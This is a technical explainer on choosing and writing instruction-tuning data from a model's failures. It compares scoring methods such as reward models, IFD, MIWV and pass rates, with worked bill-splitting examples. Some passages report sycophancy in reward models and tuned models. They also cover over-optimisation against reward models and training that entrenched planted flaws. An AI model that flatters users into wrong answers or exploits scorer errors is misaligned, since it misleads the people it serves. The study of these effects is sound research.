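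Newer reward models are much better than the one in MoDS. Malik and colleagues ask a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The MoDS reward model has an official average of 32.0%, as quoted in the model card for *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a smaller competitor. The best score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which still led the leaderboard when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote *One Bias After Another*. Bai and colleagues used each method's official code for their timings in 2026, so their version of MoDS may still have had the old reward model, which could partly explain why it did no better.

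Even the leader scores only 77.6% in maths and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", compared with 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers. A high average is also weak evidence about comparisons between instructions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine scorers, and the most accurate on the original RewardBench did not select the most helpful responses. The much newer Claude models had no edge over the six open reward models, as their selections had average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, within the open models' range.

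A scorer's errors matter more when the target model is good. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of bad responses and, by mistake, 10% of good ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 instructions.

| Good responses | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | False alarms among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |
| 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 98% | 180 | 980 | 84% |

If the scorer stays the same while the target model improves, the "failures" in the training set go from mostly real ones to mostly good responses that were scored low by mistake. A developer who reruns the procedure on an improved model should expect this.

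Lowering $\beta$ does not fully solve the problem, because the lowest scores tend to include the scorer's largest errors. If a score $s$ is the true quality $q$ plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the quality and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, half of the distance between a very low score and the average is error. With an average of 1, a response that scores −5 has an expected quality of only −2.

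If two scorers have the error rates in the table and make their mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a response cuts false alarms in the last row from 84% to 38% of flagged responses. It also misses more real failures, since only 81% of them are flagged by both. But reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Another option is to look at similar examples. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) found in *T-SHIRT* that scoring methods, including the one behind the self-guided approach, often select an example for superficial features of its wording. Their own method favours examples whose neighbours also score well. A failure-driven version could keep an instruction only if the model also fails on similar ones, which would be better evidence of a missing ability than an isolated low score. Rewording the instruction and scoring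 the same response again is unlikely to reveal a scoring error. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did that, the rewording accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in the six reward models' scores.

### One response is a small sample

Du and colleagues criticise the self-guided method for using only one reference response per instruction when many different responses would do. But MoDS also scores only one response from the target model. Suppose the model splits the gas bill correctly four times out of five. A single attempt has a 20% chance of making the instruction look necessary, so about 200 of 1,000 such instructions would look like failures.

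A single low score may reflect one unlucky response, and sampling several responses reduces this error. Suppose the developer draws four responses per instruction and requires at least three to be bad. Of 1,000 instructions that the model gets wrong one time in five, about 27 qualify, compared with about 200 for a single response. Of 1,000 that it gets wrong nine times out of ten, about 948 qualify, compared with about 900. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) scores each instruction by how the model's responses differ from each other, arguing that this is more informative than their distance from one reference response.

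Drawing several responses to each instruction takes much more compute. Answering every instruction in Alpaca once takes up to 52,000 of the compute units in the earlier estimate for MoDS. Drawing eight responses each, as a later method called IndustryLLM does, would take up to 416,000, almost as much as training on all of Alpaca. Drawing extra responses only for instructions that scored badly the first time takes less compute. This removes many of the instructions that scored badly by chance, but it does not find those that the model got right by luck.

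When an instruction has several scored responses, we can also compute a measure that the constants don't affect. *CROWDSELECT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which 19 language models answered each instruction and three reward models scored the answers. It defines an instruction's difficulty as the negative of its mean score, and its separability as the variance of its scores. Adding $c(x)$ to every score changes the difficulty but not the separability.

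When each measure was used to select training data for four models with 3 billion parameters, separability gave better results than difficulty on both benchmarks for every model except the tuned version of Llama 3.2. This fits the idea that the constants make difficulty less reliable, but separability may also help by selecting instructions that have a good response to train on. If the scores for an instruction vary widely, at least one model has probably written a good response. If every score is low, the instruction may be impossible or unclear. Both measures describe what is hard for a group of models, so they cannot replace a test of the target model.

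### Length, hedging and style

More samples do not help if the reward model makes the same mistake every time. Fein and colleagues tested the reward model from MoDS and four newer ones for such mistakes. They took school maths problems and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one of similar length. The MoDS reward model gave the correct solution a higher score 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. After a language model rewrote the correct solutions at more than twice the length, the figure rose to 83.7%.

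They then removed the part of the reward model's internal representation that tracks length. Its accuracy was then 45.8% with short correct solutions and 46.6% with long ones, so its apparent success in this test had come from length. This result may understate how well the reward model works in general. On the official leaderboard it scores 50.3% in maths, where guessing gets 25%. Fein and colleagues also report average scores for it very close to 0.5, with little spread, while the examples from Du and colleagues range from −3.09 to 6.44, so the two groups may have run it differently.

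If the bias was present in MoDS, it affected both filters. Long reference responses would pass more easily, and short but correct responses from the initial model would look like failures. The final training set would favour instructions with long reference responses, which could explain some of the improvement in 2023, since chatbots judged the results. Du and colleagues do not report how long the responses were.

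Replacing the old reward model can reverse the bias. Developers have trained newer ones not to reward length, and some of these models penalise it. One from the Allen Institute for AI scored the correct solution higher than an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56.2% when it was long. With such a scorer, a model that explains its working at length could appear to need more maths training when it doesn't.

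Expressions of doubt also reduced the reward models' accuracy, which fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers. A target model that is right but cautious would therefore get low review scores, and training it on more confident reference responses could teach it to sound sure when it isn't. All five reward models also scored some language models' writing styles higher than others, although these correlations were mostly weak. A developer might therefore find different "failures" in two target models that are equally good but write differently.

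Other possible biases include the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the instruction. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for these as well as length. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that also covers sentiment, assertiveness and deference to the user. A developer can check for the simplest biases by comparing the lengths and formatting of the responses above and below $\beta$.

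Correcting a bias in the scores can make them more accurate. When Fein and colleagues removed the length signal from the Allen Institute's reward model, its accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on short ones hardly changed.

### Over-optimisation

Reward models become less trustworthy the harder someone optimises against them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used one large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Optimising responses for the smaller models' scores first raised the large model's scores and then lowered them, as the optimisation began to exploit the smaller models' errors.

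The problem persists with current reward models, and fixing one bias can bring out another. Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the leading Skywork reward model and a penalty for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone rather than replaced by another.

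MoDS optimises against its reward model much less than reinforcement learning does. It selects instructions from a fixed dataset and trains on existing reference responses, so the target model never learns to write whatever scores highest. Keeping only the extreme scores is still a form of optimisation, and its effect grows if developers repeat the cycle with the same reward model. Each round of training should fix some of the real failures that the reward model can detect, leaving its errors as a larger share of the low scores. A developer who corrects the scores for length should also check whether the new selection contains more answers in some other style, such as cautious ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking several biases at once, on responses from the models that the correction will affect.

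### Failures that score well

Good responses with low scores waste training examples, but someone can find them by reading the selected data. Bad responses with high scores are harder to notice because they are never selected.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a likely example. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The MoDS reward model then favoured the user's wrong answer 63% of the time, and the best of the newer models did so 24% of the time. If a tenant wrongly insists that their share of the gas bill is £20 and the target model agrees, the response may well score above $\beta$, and MoDS would then treat the model as competent at this kind of request. Removing a single direction from the reward model worked for length but not for sycophancy, because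 it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows how such a blind spot can enter a trained model. In one experiment, models with planted flaws wrote several responses to each prompt and were then trained on the one that the leading Skywork reward model scored highest. This consistently made sycophancy worse. MoDS does not train on the target model's own responses, so it would mostly leave sycophancy unchanged. But its first filter uses the same kind of score, and reference responses that flatter the user could pass it easily.

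Adding another reward model offers limited protection, since all five that Fein and colleagues tested were sycophantic to some degree. Checks that don't use a reward model are more promising. Maths problems often have a known final answer, and a short program can confirm that a response avoids the letter u. For other instructions, a judge model can compare the response with the reference response or with written criteria, as Gupta and colleagues do. Judges and reward models have different strengths. In tests by Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 89.8% in maths, against 77.6% for the leading Skywork reward model, but did slightly worse on precise instructions.

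People need to read some of the responses that scored well to find failures that no automatic check covers. If a random sample of 300 contains no bad responses, the true rate of hidden failures is probably below 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the sample size. If several responses are bad in the same way, developers can add training examples for that weakness, regardless of the review scores.

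## What other signs of failure can be used?

Developers can also look for failures without a reward model. Some methods measure how low a probability the target model assigns to the reference response, with or without extra text in the prompt. Others predict difficulty from the results of many models, or check the target model's answers against a known solution.

### High loss on the reference response

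The simplest signal is the training loss on the reference response, averaged over its tokens. Computing it takes one forward pass per example, without generating any text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this average, so both rank the examples in the same order.

Choosing the examples with the highest loss works badly. In *RICO*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 15% subsets of Alpaca chosen in several ways. The highest-perplexity examples gave an average score of 36.80 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 40.52 for random examples and 41.31 for the lowest-perplexity examples.

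One likely reason is that a high loss can come from a wrong reference response. In the earlier example, the dataset gives £15 as 15% of £80. A model that would correctly answer £12 gives "£15" a low probability, so the example looks like a failure, and training on it would teach the model the wrong answer. An unfamiliar style also raises the loss. If the model would write the landlord a friendly email and the reference is stiff and legalistic, the loss is high even though either email would be acceptable.

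A model can also fail on an example where its loss is low. Suppose the reference response for the gas bill has 60 tokens, and 59 of them have an average loss of 0.5. If the model gives the token with the deciding number a probability of 90%, the overall average is 0.49. If it gives that token only 5%, it will probably get the sum wrong, but the average rises only to 0.54. The model also predicts each token from the reference's correct working up to that point, so the loss doesn't measure what happens after the model makes a mistake of its own.

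### Instruction-Following Difficulty

Some responses are hard to predict whatever the instruction, and the self-guided method that Du and colleagues compared with MoDS tries to correct for this. It comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, and its score is called Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). The score is the model's average loss on the reference response given the instruction, divided by its average loss on the response alone:

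$$\text{IFD}_\theta(x, y) = \frac{L_\theta(y \mid x)}{L_\theta(y)}.$$

A score near 0 means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A score near 1 means it barely helps, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model has trouble following the instruction. They drop examples that score above 1, because the instruction and response probably don't belong together, and train on the highest-scoring examples that remain. The losses in this table are invented.

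| Example | Loss with instruction | Loss without | IFD | Perplexity version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email about a boiler | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Split the gas bill | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| List the days of the week | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Split the water bill, paired with a poem by mistake | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 1.22 |

The gas bill's score is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. A developer going by loss alone would pick the boiler email before the gas bill. IFD reverses that order because the instruction halves the loss on the email but removes only a quarter of the loss on the bill.

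Later papers often divide perplexities instead of losses, which gives $e^{L(y \mid x) - L(y)}$. Both versions equal 1 when the instruction leaves the loss unchanged, but they can rank examples differently. In the table, the perplexity version ranks the days of the week above the gas bill, although the model already predicts the days of the week well. Fu and colleagues describe a similar case where the instruction makes every token about 1% more likely. The response would score 0.99 and look valuable, even though none of its tokens depends much on the instruction. They also found that replacing "average" with "mean" in one maths instruction made the example's score drop sharply.

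In the original experiments, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B for one pass on 1,000 varied examples, then used it to compute an IFD score for every example in the dataset. A model tuned on the top-scoring 5% of Alpaca beat one tuned on all of it. Three people compared the two models' answers to 100 instructions and preferred the 5% model's on 49 and the full-data model's on 26. Random subsets and subsets chosen for high loss did worse than the full dataset, and subsets with low IFD scores did worst. However, the 5% model scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 36.51 against 41.73 for the full-data model.

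IFD less clearly measures weakness. The highest-scoring instructions in Alpaca mostly asked for stories, lists and explanations, and the lowest-scoring ones asked for edits to a sentence. You would expect this even from a model that did both well, because an edited sentence mostly repeats words from the instruction, while a request for a story allows many possible responses.

The score also depends less on the target model than the method's name suggests. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the IFD rankings of Llama 2 7B with those of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.80 on three datasets, and the two models' top 5% shared 24% to 42% of their examples. Using GPT-2 made selection about 20 times faster, and the resulting models still beat those tuned on the full data. But GPT-2 can do very few of these tasks,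 so its scores can hardly show which ones a much larger model fails.

Even truly difficult examples may not help with other tasks. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measured how much each example, when placed in the prompt, lowered the IFD of related ones. The top 10% by this measure shared only 10.1% of its examples with the top 10% by IFD on Alpaca-GPT4, and 14.4% on another dataset. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. Over the full lists, the correlations were positive but modest, at 0.39 and 0.26. (The abstract calls the relationship negative.)

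### A worked example in the prompt

The Model Instruction Weakness Value (MIWV) tests whether the target model can make use of a similar example. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2026), find the most similar other instruction in the dataset and put it in the prompt with its reference response. If $C$ is this worked example, the score is

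$$\text{MIWV}(x, y) = L_\theta(y \mid x, C) - L_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A positive MIWV score means that the worked example made the reference response less likely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the basic ability for that kind of instruction, and they train on the examples with the highest scores. Both terms in MIWV are losses on the reference response, so the model never writes a response of its own, although they describe the score as a comparison of the model's responses.

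Suppose using the water bill as the worked example for the gas bill lowers the loss from 0.9 to 0.6, giving an MIWV of −0.3. If using a list of months as the example for the days of the week raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.25, the MIWV is +0.05, so the days of the week rank higher. An easy instruction can therefore outrank a hard one because its loss is already low and can't fall much. The gas bill may even be the better choice for training, since one example was enough to help.

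Jiang and colleagues' main claim is that tuning on the top 1% of the data beats tuning on the full dataset. They tested this on Alpaca and on WizardLM, a set of 63,655 instructions of varying complexity, and averaged the results of three runs. Here the winning score is measured against the model tuned on the full dataset, and the benchmark average covers four standard tests.

| Model and dataset | Examples in top 1% | Winning score | Benchmark average, top 1% | Benchmark average, full data |
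|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 520 | 1.127 | 56.17 | 55.25 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 520 | 1.063 | 60.36 | 58.78 |
| Llama 2 7B, WizardLM | 636 | 1.048 | 55.45 | 55.02 |
| Llama 2 13B, WizardLM | 636 | 1.043 | 60.30 | 60.23 |

The claim holds in all four cases, but only barely on WizardLM. The top 15% had a higher winning score every time. Full Alpaca is also easy to beat with some models. In the RICO experiments, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37.95 after training on all of it, which was lower than its average after training on a random 15%. Jiang and colleagues found that random subsets did worse than full Alpaca, but they used the older LLaMA 7B and a chatbot judge.

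The advantage shrinks on a collection of more conventional language tasks, according to an appendix to the preprint of *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). With training data from 500 tasks, the full set scored 50.03, the top 10% by MIWV scored 48.64, and the top 30% scored 50.32. Subsets chosen by IFD did not beat the full set at any size.

MIWV also did much better than IFD on one test set judged by a chatbot. The top 5% of Alpaca had a winning score of 1.211 when chosen by MIWV and 0.853 when chosen by IFD. But Li and colleagues had found that 5% chosen by IFD beat full Alpaca with the same base model, so this re-test may have understated IFD's performance. Selection took 85 minutes with MIWV, 161 with IFD and 8 with the GPT-2 version.

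A high MIWV can mean only that the dataset has no similar example, so the prompt contains something irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues accept this because it adds variety. An instruction may also look like a weakness just because its closest match is short, since MIWV doesn't correct for prompt length. Yang and colleagues observed that perplexity tends to fall as the prompt gets longer, even when the added text is meaningless, so they compare each example with random text of the same length.

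Variety could explain much of MIWV's success. Its highest-scoring examples are spread evenly across Alpaca, while IFD's are concentrated in certain areas. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested perplexity and four other difficulty scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions. One of the four, like IFD, compares the probability of a response with and without its input. Random selection often did as well as the difficulty scores or better. Accuracy after training tended to be lower when a selection's mix of topics differed more from the full dataset's, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers who use any difficulty score should check which topics their selection leaves out.

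### Difficulty predicted from other models

In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) built a scorer that predicts how likely an average model is to fail an instruction. They collected about 20,000 examples and graded answers to each from up to 18 models. They dropped any example that every model failed, because it was probably faulty, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the difficulty of new instructions.

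This scorer took nearly 300,000 graded answers to build, but it can rate any instruction in one forward pass. Like the measures in CROWDSELECT, though, it never tests the target model. Mirza and colleagues also subtracted each model's mean score on the question's source dataset before averaging the results. A typical competition problem and a typical school problem can therefore get similar difficulty scores.

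Grading errors affect the scorer as well. GPT-4o did worse than some small models on certain datasets because it gave correct answers in the wrong format, and the grading software marked them wrong.

Mirza and colleagues multiply each example's difficulty by a separate score for the quality of its reference response, then pick examples from different clusters and task types. Mistral 7B did better on average when fine-tuned on 50,000 examples chosen this way than on all 707,000. The full method also did better than choosing by difficulty alone, so we can learn little from this result about how useful the difficulty score is. When Mirza and colleagues made two task types dominate the pool, no method clearly beat random choice.

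### Passing a test or matching an answer

For some instructions, a program can compare a final number with the known solution or run the model's code against tests. A developer can have the target model try several times and calculate its pass rate, which *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) defines as

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Unlike a loss, this measures what the model actually writes, and it can credit a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference.

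Pass rates estimated from only a few attempts are imprecise. If the true pass rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five attempts and 9 with 32. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) counts a training example as unlearned if fewer than 20% of five attempts succeed, meaning all five fail. A model that gets the question right one time in three still has a 13% chance of failing all five.

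The questions with the lowest pass rates may not be the best for training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, grouped maths problems by how often a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model failed them in 32 attempts. With small training sets, problems that it failed less than 25% of the time worked best. With larger sets, the best range was 25% to 50%. They found the same pattern when they measured difficulty by loss or solution length. The pass rates came from a much larger model than the ones they trained, so even the "easy" problems may have been hard for the smaller models. *SwS* (2025) keeps new problems that the target model itself passes 25% to 75% of the time, although it uses them for reinforcement learning. MoDS has no lower limit and takes everything below $\beta$.

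Checks can miss real failures or report false ones. A model can get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, and weak tests can pass faulty code. If the reference answer is wrong, the check may mark a capable model wrong on every attempt.

Measuring pass rates also takes a lot of compute. By the earlier estimate for Alpaca, 32 attempts per instruction would take over three times as much as training on the full dataset. Many of its instructions, such as the emails, also have no answer to check. A developer could use pass rates for maths and code, and review scores for the rest, since both depend on what the target model writes. The loss-based scores are more useful for narrowing down a large dataset first, as long as the developer doesn't treat them as proof of failure.

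| Signal | What it measures | Cost per example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | How unlikely the target finds the reference response | One forward pass | Picks wrong references and unfamiliar styles |
| IFD | How little the instruction helps predict the reference | Two forward passes, possibly by a tiny model | Picks open-ended tasks |
| MIWV | Whether a similar example makes the reference less likely | Two forward passes and a search | Picks instructions with no good match |
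| Predicted difficulty | How likely an average model is to fail | One forward pass, after building the scorer | Misses the target's own weaknesses |
| Pass rate | How often the target's answers are correct | Several written answers and a check | Penalises correct answers if the format or the reference is wrong |
| Review score | How a reward model rates the target's answer | One written answer and a reward model pass | Depends on length, style and the instruction |

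## Is it better to reuse the failed examples or to write new ones?

Training a model on the instructions it failed, as MoDS does, takes less work than writing new ones, because the reference responses already exist. But the dataset may contain very few examples of the skill the model lacks.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples, and only 15 involve splitting a bill between people who stayed for different lengths of time. A quality filter removes five of those because their reference responses are wrong, and the model fails eight of the remaining ten. Training on those eight may teach the model little more than their answers. There is no reason to expect a dataset to contain many examples of the skills a particular model lacks. When He and colleagues listed the ten skills most often missing from the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the list poorly matched the ten most common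 skills in the MATH training set.

If the reused failures come from a test, the model's score on that test also means little. Liu and colleagues avoided this with Instella-MoE by using the failed questions only for diagnosis.

### The same diagnosis, with old and new questions

He and colleagues compared selection and synthesis directly. Each training set had 9,500 examples built from about 4,000 different questions, and GPT-4o mini was the teacher. They repeated the comparison with a simpler diagnosis, in which they found questions similar to the failed ones instead of identifying missing skills. The table gives the average of nine maths scores.

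| Target model | Basis for targeting | Existing questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Missing skills | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Similarity to failed questions | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Missing skills | 44.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Similarity to failed questions | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Writing new questions added at most 0.7 points, while targeting skills instead of similar questions added 2.5 to 4.2. Even the 0.7-point gain is doubtful, because it comes entirely from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The Llama model trained on new questions solved two more of them than the one trained on existing questions. On the MATH test, the model trained on new questions did slightly worse (50.2% against 51.5%).

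However, this comparison favors selection, because MATH comes with 7,500 training questions on the same subjects as its test, which left plenty to choose from. The teacher had also rewritten the solutions to the existing questions, so both training sets benefited from its help. With a dataset this good, the extra work of writing new questions is hard to justify. Synthesis should help more when the dataset doesn't cover the skill, but this experiment doesn't test that.

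### How new examples are written

Most methods for writing new examples follow roughly these steps:

1. Have the target model answer a set of instructions, and collect the failures.
2. Work out what several failures have in common, and describe that weakness in words.
3. Have a teacher model write new instructions that call for the missing skill, with a good response to each.
4. Remove new examples that are wrong, repetitive or too close to a test question.
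5. Fine-tune the target model on the rest.

A developer could skip step 2 and ask the teacher to vary each failed instruction. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) explains that this tends to produce near-copies. The teacher keeps the same situation and reasoning and changes only the surface details. Suppose the model fails to split a £60 gas bill between three tenants, one of whom was away for half the month. (Sharing in proportion to time gives £24, £24 and £12.) A teacher might turn this into a £75 water bill. If told that the weakness is "sharing costs in proportion to time", it can write about a holiday cottage that one guest left early, or a car that two sisters leased for different numbers of months.

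Two failures with the same cause can look different. Yuan and Qian asked a model that operates apps to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, and it followed five of the six. They also asked it to accept all pending Venmo payment requests from roommates and coworkers, and it accepted two out of ten. In both cases it had read only the first page of results. Their system, Forge, groups these failures as "incomplete paginated search" and writes new tasks for that weakness.

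It writes four kinds of variant, which the gas bill can illustrate:

| Variant | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Practise the skill in a new setting | Split the cost of a cottage that one of three guests left halfway through |
| Negative | Show where the correction doesn't apply | Split an insurance bill that the tenants agreed to share equally |
| Boundary | Change the detail that decides the answer | Split the same gas bill, but the absent tenant has agreed to pay a full share |
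| Stress | Add distractions | Split the same gas bill, given everyone's rent, age and deposit as well |

With positive variants alone, the model might learn to charge absent people less even when they had agreed to pay in full.

A second model then uses tools such as a search engine to check each new example. On the four tasks for which Yuan and Qian give details, it accepted 73% to 98% of the examples. Of the 25 it rejected for quality, 18 had faults such as a wrong answer or incomplete evidence.

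Forge mainly uses the new examples to improve a model's prompt, without changing its weights. Searching for better prompts without new examples gave an average score of 64.2 across eight benchmarks. The average fell to 62.4 when Yuan and Qian added new examples based on randomly chosen training examples. It rose to 68.2 when descriptions of the failures guided the writing, and to 72.2 when the four kinds of variant were added. So new examples helped only when they addressed known failures.

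Yuan and Qian also trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning on three of the benchmarks. Adding Forge's examples to the original training data raised the scores by 4 to 8 points with the same number of training steps. They did not try adding untargeted new examples here, so the gain could come from more varied data.

*ZenGen* (2026) applies a similar idea to social reasoning, such as working out what each person in a story knows. It tests which social abilities a model lacks, builds training data for those abilities, and then combines supervised fine-tuning, distillation from a teacher model and reinforcement learning. The resulting models did better than their base models on five benchmarks, but the training has so many stages that we can't tell how much the diagnosis contributed.

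### Two accounts of Infinity Instruct

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has used failures to build instruction datasets of about 1.5 million examples and has published two accounts of the work.

*Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) selects 1.2 million instructions for difficulty and variety and has a model rewrite them into harder ones. GPT-4 then grades the responses that several open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, give to the rewritten instructions. If any of these models responds badly, the instruction goes into the next round of rewriting. This concentrates effort on hard instructions, but a harder version may not address the original error. For example, a rewrite of the gas bill problem could add two more tenants and a late fee when the model still has trouble accounting for the absence.

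Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, add an explicit diagnosis. They have a fine-tuned model answer instructions that come with reference responses, and a stronger model compares each answer with its reference and identifies the missing skill or knowledge. They then prompt the stronger model to act as a teacher whose student has this deficiency and to write several questions that would help, most of them difficult and in varied formats.

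Du, Zhao and colleagues also tagged about 7 million instructions by skill and topic, which shows how thinly a dataset can cover rare skills. After merging similar tags, they treated any that appeared fewer than 100 times as noise and removed them, leaving 21,378. Some of the discarded tags may have been mistakes, but this kind of cut-off can also hide rare skills that a model needs to practise.

The datasets as a whole work well. Du, Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on theirs and scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 35.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. Tuning on the best of the other open datasets they list, which has about a fifth as many examples, gave scores of 22.7 and 14.9. However, neither group tests how much the diagnosis contributes. Li, Du and colleagues vary only the datasets and the order of training, while Du, Zhao and colleagues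 compare subsets that differ in difficulty and variety. The gains could come from the careful selection, the rewriting or the strength of the models that wrote the data.

One pattern in the earlier account does fit the idea that failures are specific to a model. The overall conversation score rose most for Mistral and Llama, the families named there as sources of failures. Compared with each developer's own tuned version, the gain was 12.9 points for Mistral 7B and 9.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and only 0.9 for Qwen2 7B and 0.4 for Yi 1.5 9B. But the developers' versions differed in quality, and Mistral's had the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve.

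### Working out which skill is weak

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CDS*, borrow their diagnosis from educational testing. They have Qwen2 72B Instruct label each question with the "knowledge components" it requires, such as percentages or geometry. The target model's accuracy on component $k$ is then

$$\text{Acc}(k) = \frac{\sum_i c_i \, q_{ik}}{\sum_i q_{ik}},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly, and $q_{ik}$ is 1 if that question requires component $k$. Otherwise they are 0.

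This calculation counts a failed question against every skill the question requires. Suppose that ten questions require addition, four of them also require proportions, and the model fails only those four. Its accuracy is 0% on proportions and 60% on addition, even though it can add correctly. Proportions still stand out as the weaker skill, because six questions test addition without them. If the two skills always appeared together, their scores would be identical and would not show which one was causing the errors.

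CDS also counts a component as weak if it is rare in the dataset, however accurate the model is on it, so some of the new examples may cover things the model already does well. In a second diagnosis, Qwen2 72B reads each wrong answer and identifies the component behind the error. It writes new questions based on both diagnoses, rewrites some of them, and combines others into questions that need several components.

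After a check for errors, each new example gets a score that adds up over its components:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_k \Big[ w_1 \log\big(\text{Acc}(k) + \epsilon\big) + w_2 \log\big(\text{Freq}(k) + \epsilon\big) \Big].$$

Here $\text{Freq}(k)$ is how often the component appears among the new examples, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Zhao, Han and colleagues drop examples that score more than one standard deviation below the average, intending to keep those that cover weak and rare components. This works only if the weights are negative. The logarithm of 20% is −1.6 and that of 90% is −0.1, so positive weights would give the model's strong components higher scores than its weak ones.

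CDS raised Qwen1.5 7B Chat's average score on six tests of coding, maths and school subjects from 44.9 to 51.6, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 45.7 to 51.2. Training on existing examples for the same subjects slightly lowered both averages. But those examples were not chosen based on the models' failures, so this doesn't show that new examples are better than well-chosen existing ones. Most of the improvement was in maths. Llama's score on GSM8K rose by 11.1 points, while its two coding scores rose by 2.0 and 0.6.

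LLM2LLM, an earlier method, writes new questions from failed ones without first identifying which component is weak, so comparing it with CDS gives more direct evidence on whether that step helps. With the same number of examples, LLM2LLM averaged 47.3 for Qwen and 44.9 for Llama, well below CDS. This is some evidence for identifying the weakness first, although CDS's extra rewriting and filtering could also explain the difference.

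A test of the scoring formula gives less support to targeting. Zhao, Han and colleagues picked subsets of CDS's new examples in several ways and trained Qwen1.5 on each. Subsets picked with their score gave averages of 49.1 in maths and 37.3 in coding, compared with 45.8 and 34.6 for random subsets. Picking the examples with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 48.9 and 37.2, without using any information about what the model had got wrong. All of these subsets came from data already aimed at weaknesses, so the test only compares methods for the final selection.

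### Training a model to find failures

So far, the search for weaknesses has started from a fixed set of questions. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes ReverseGen, a method that can find weaknesses outside such a set. It trains a separate model, the proposer, to write instructions that the target model fails on.

The proposer first learns from examples to write instructions of the right kind. The target model answers a batch of them, and each instruction it fails, $x^+$, forms a pair with one it handles well, $x^-$. The proposer then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which lowers the loss

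$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M(x^+ \mid z)}{M_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid z)} - \beta \log \frac{M(x^- \mid z)}{M_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid z)}\right).$$

$M$ is the proposer's probability of writing an instruction after prompt $z$, and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a fixed copy of the proposer from before this round of training. The loss falls as the proposer becomes more likely than the copy to write $x^+$ and less likely to write $x^-$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the proposer close to the copy. After several rounds, the proposer writes the instructions used to train the target model.

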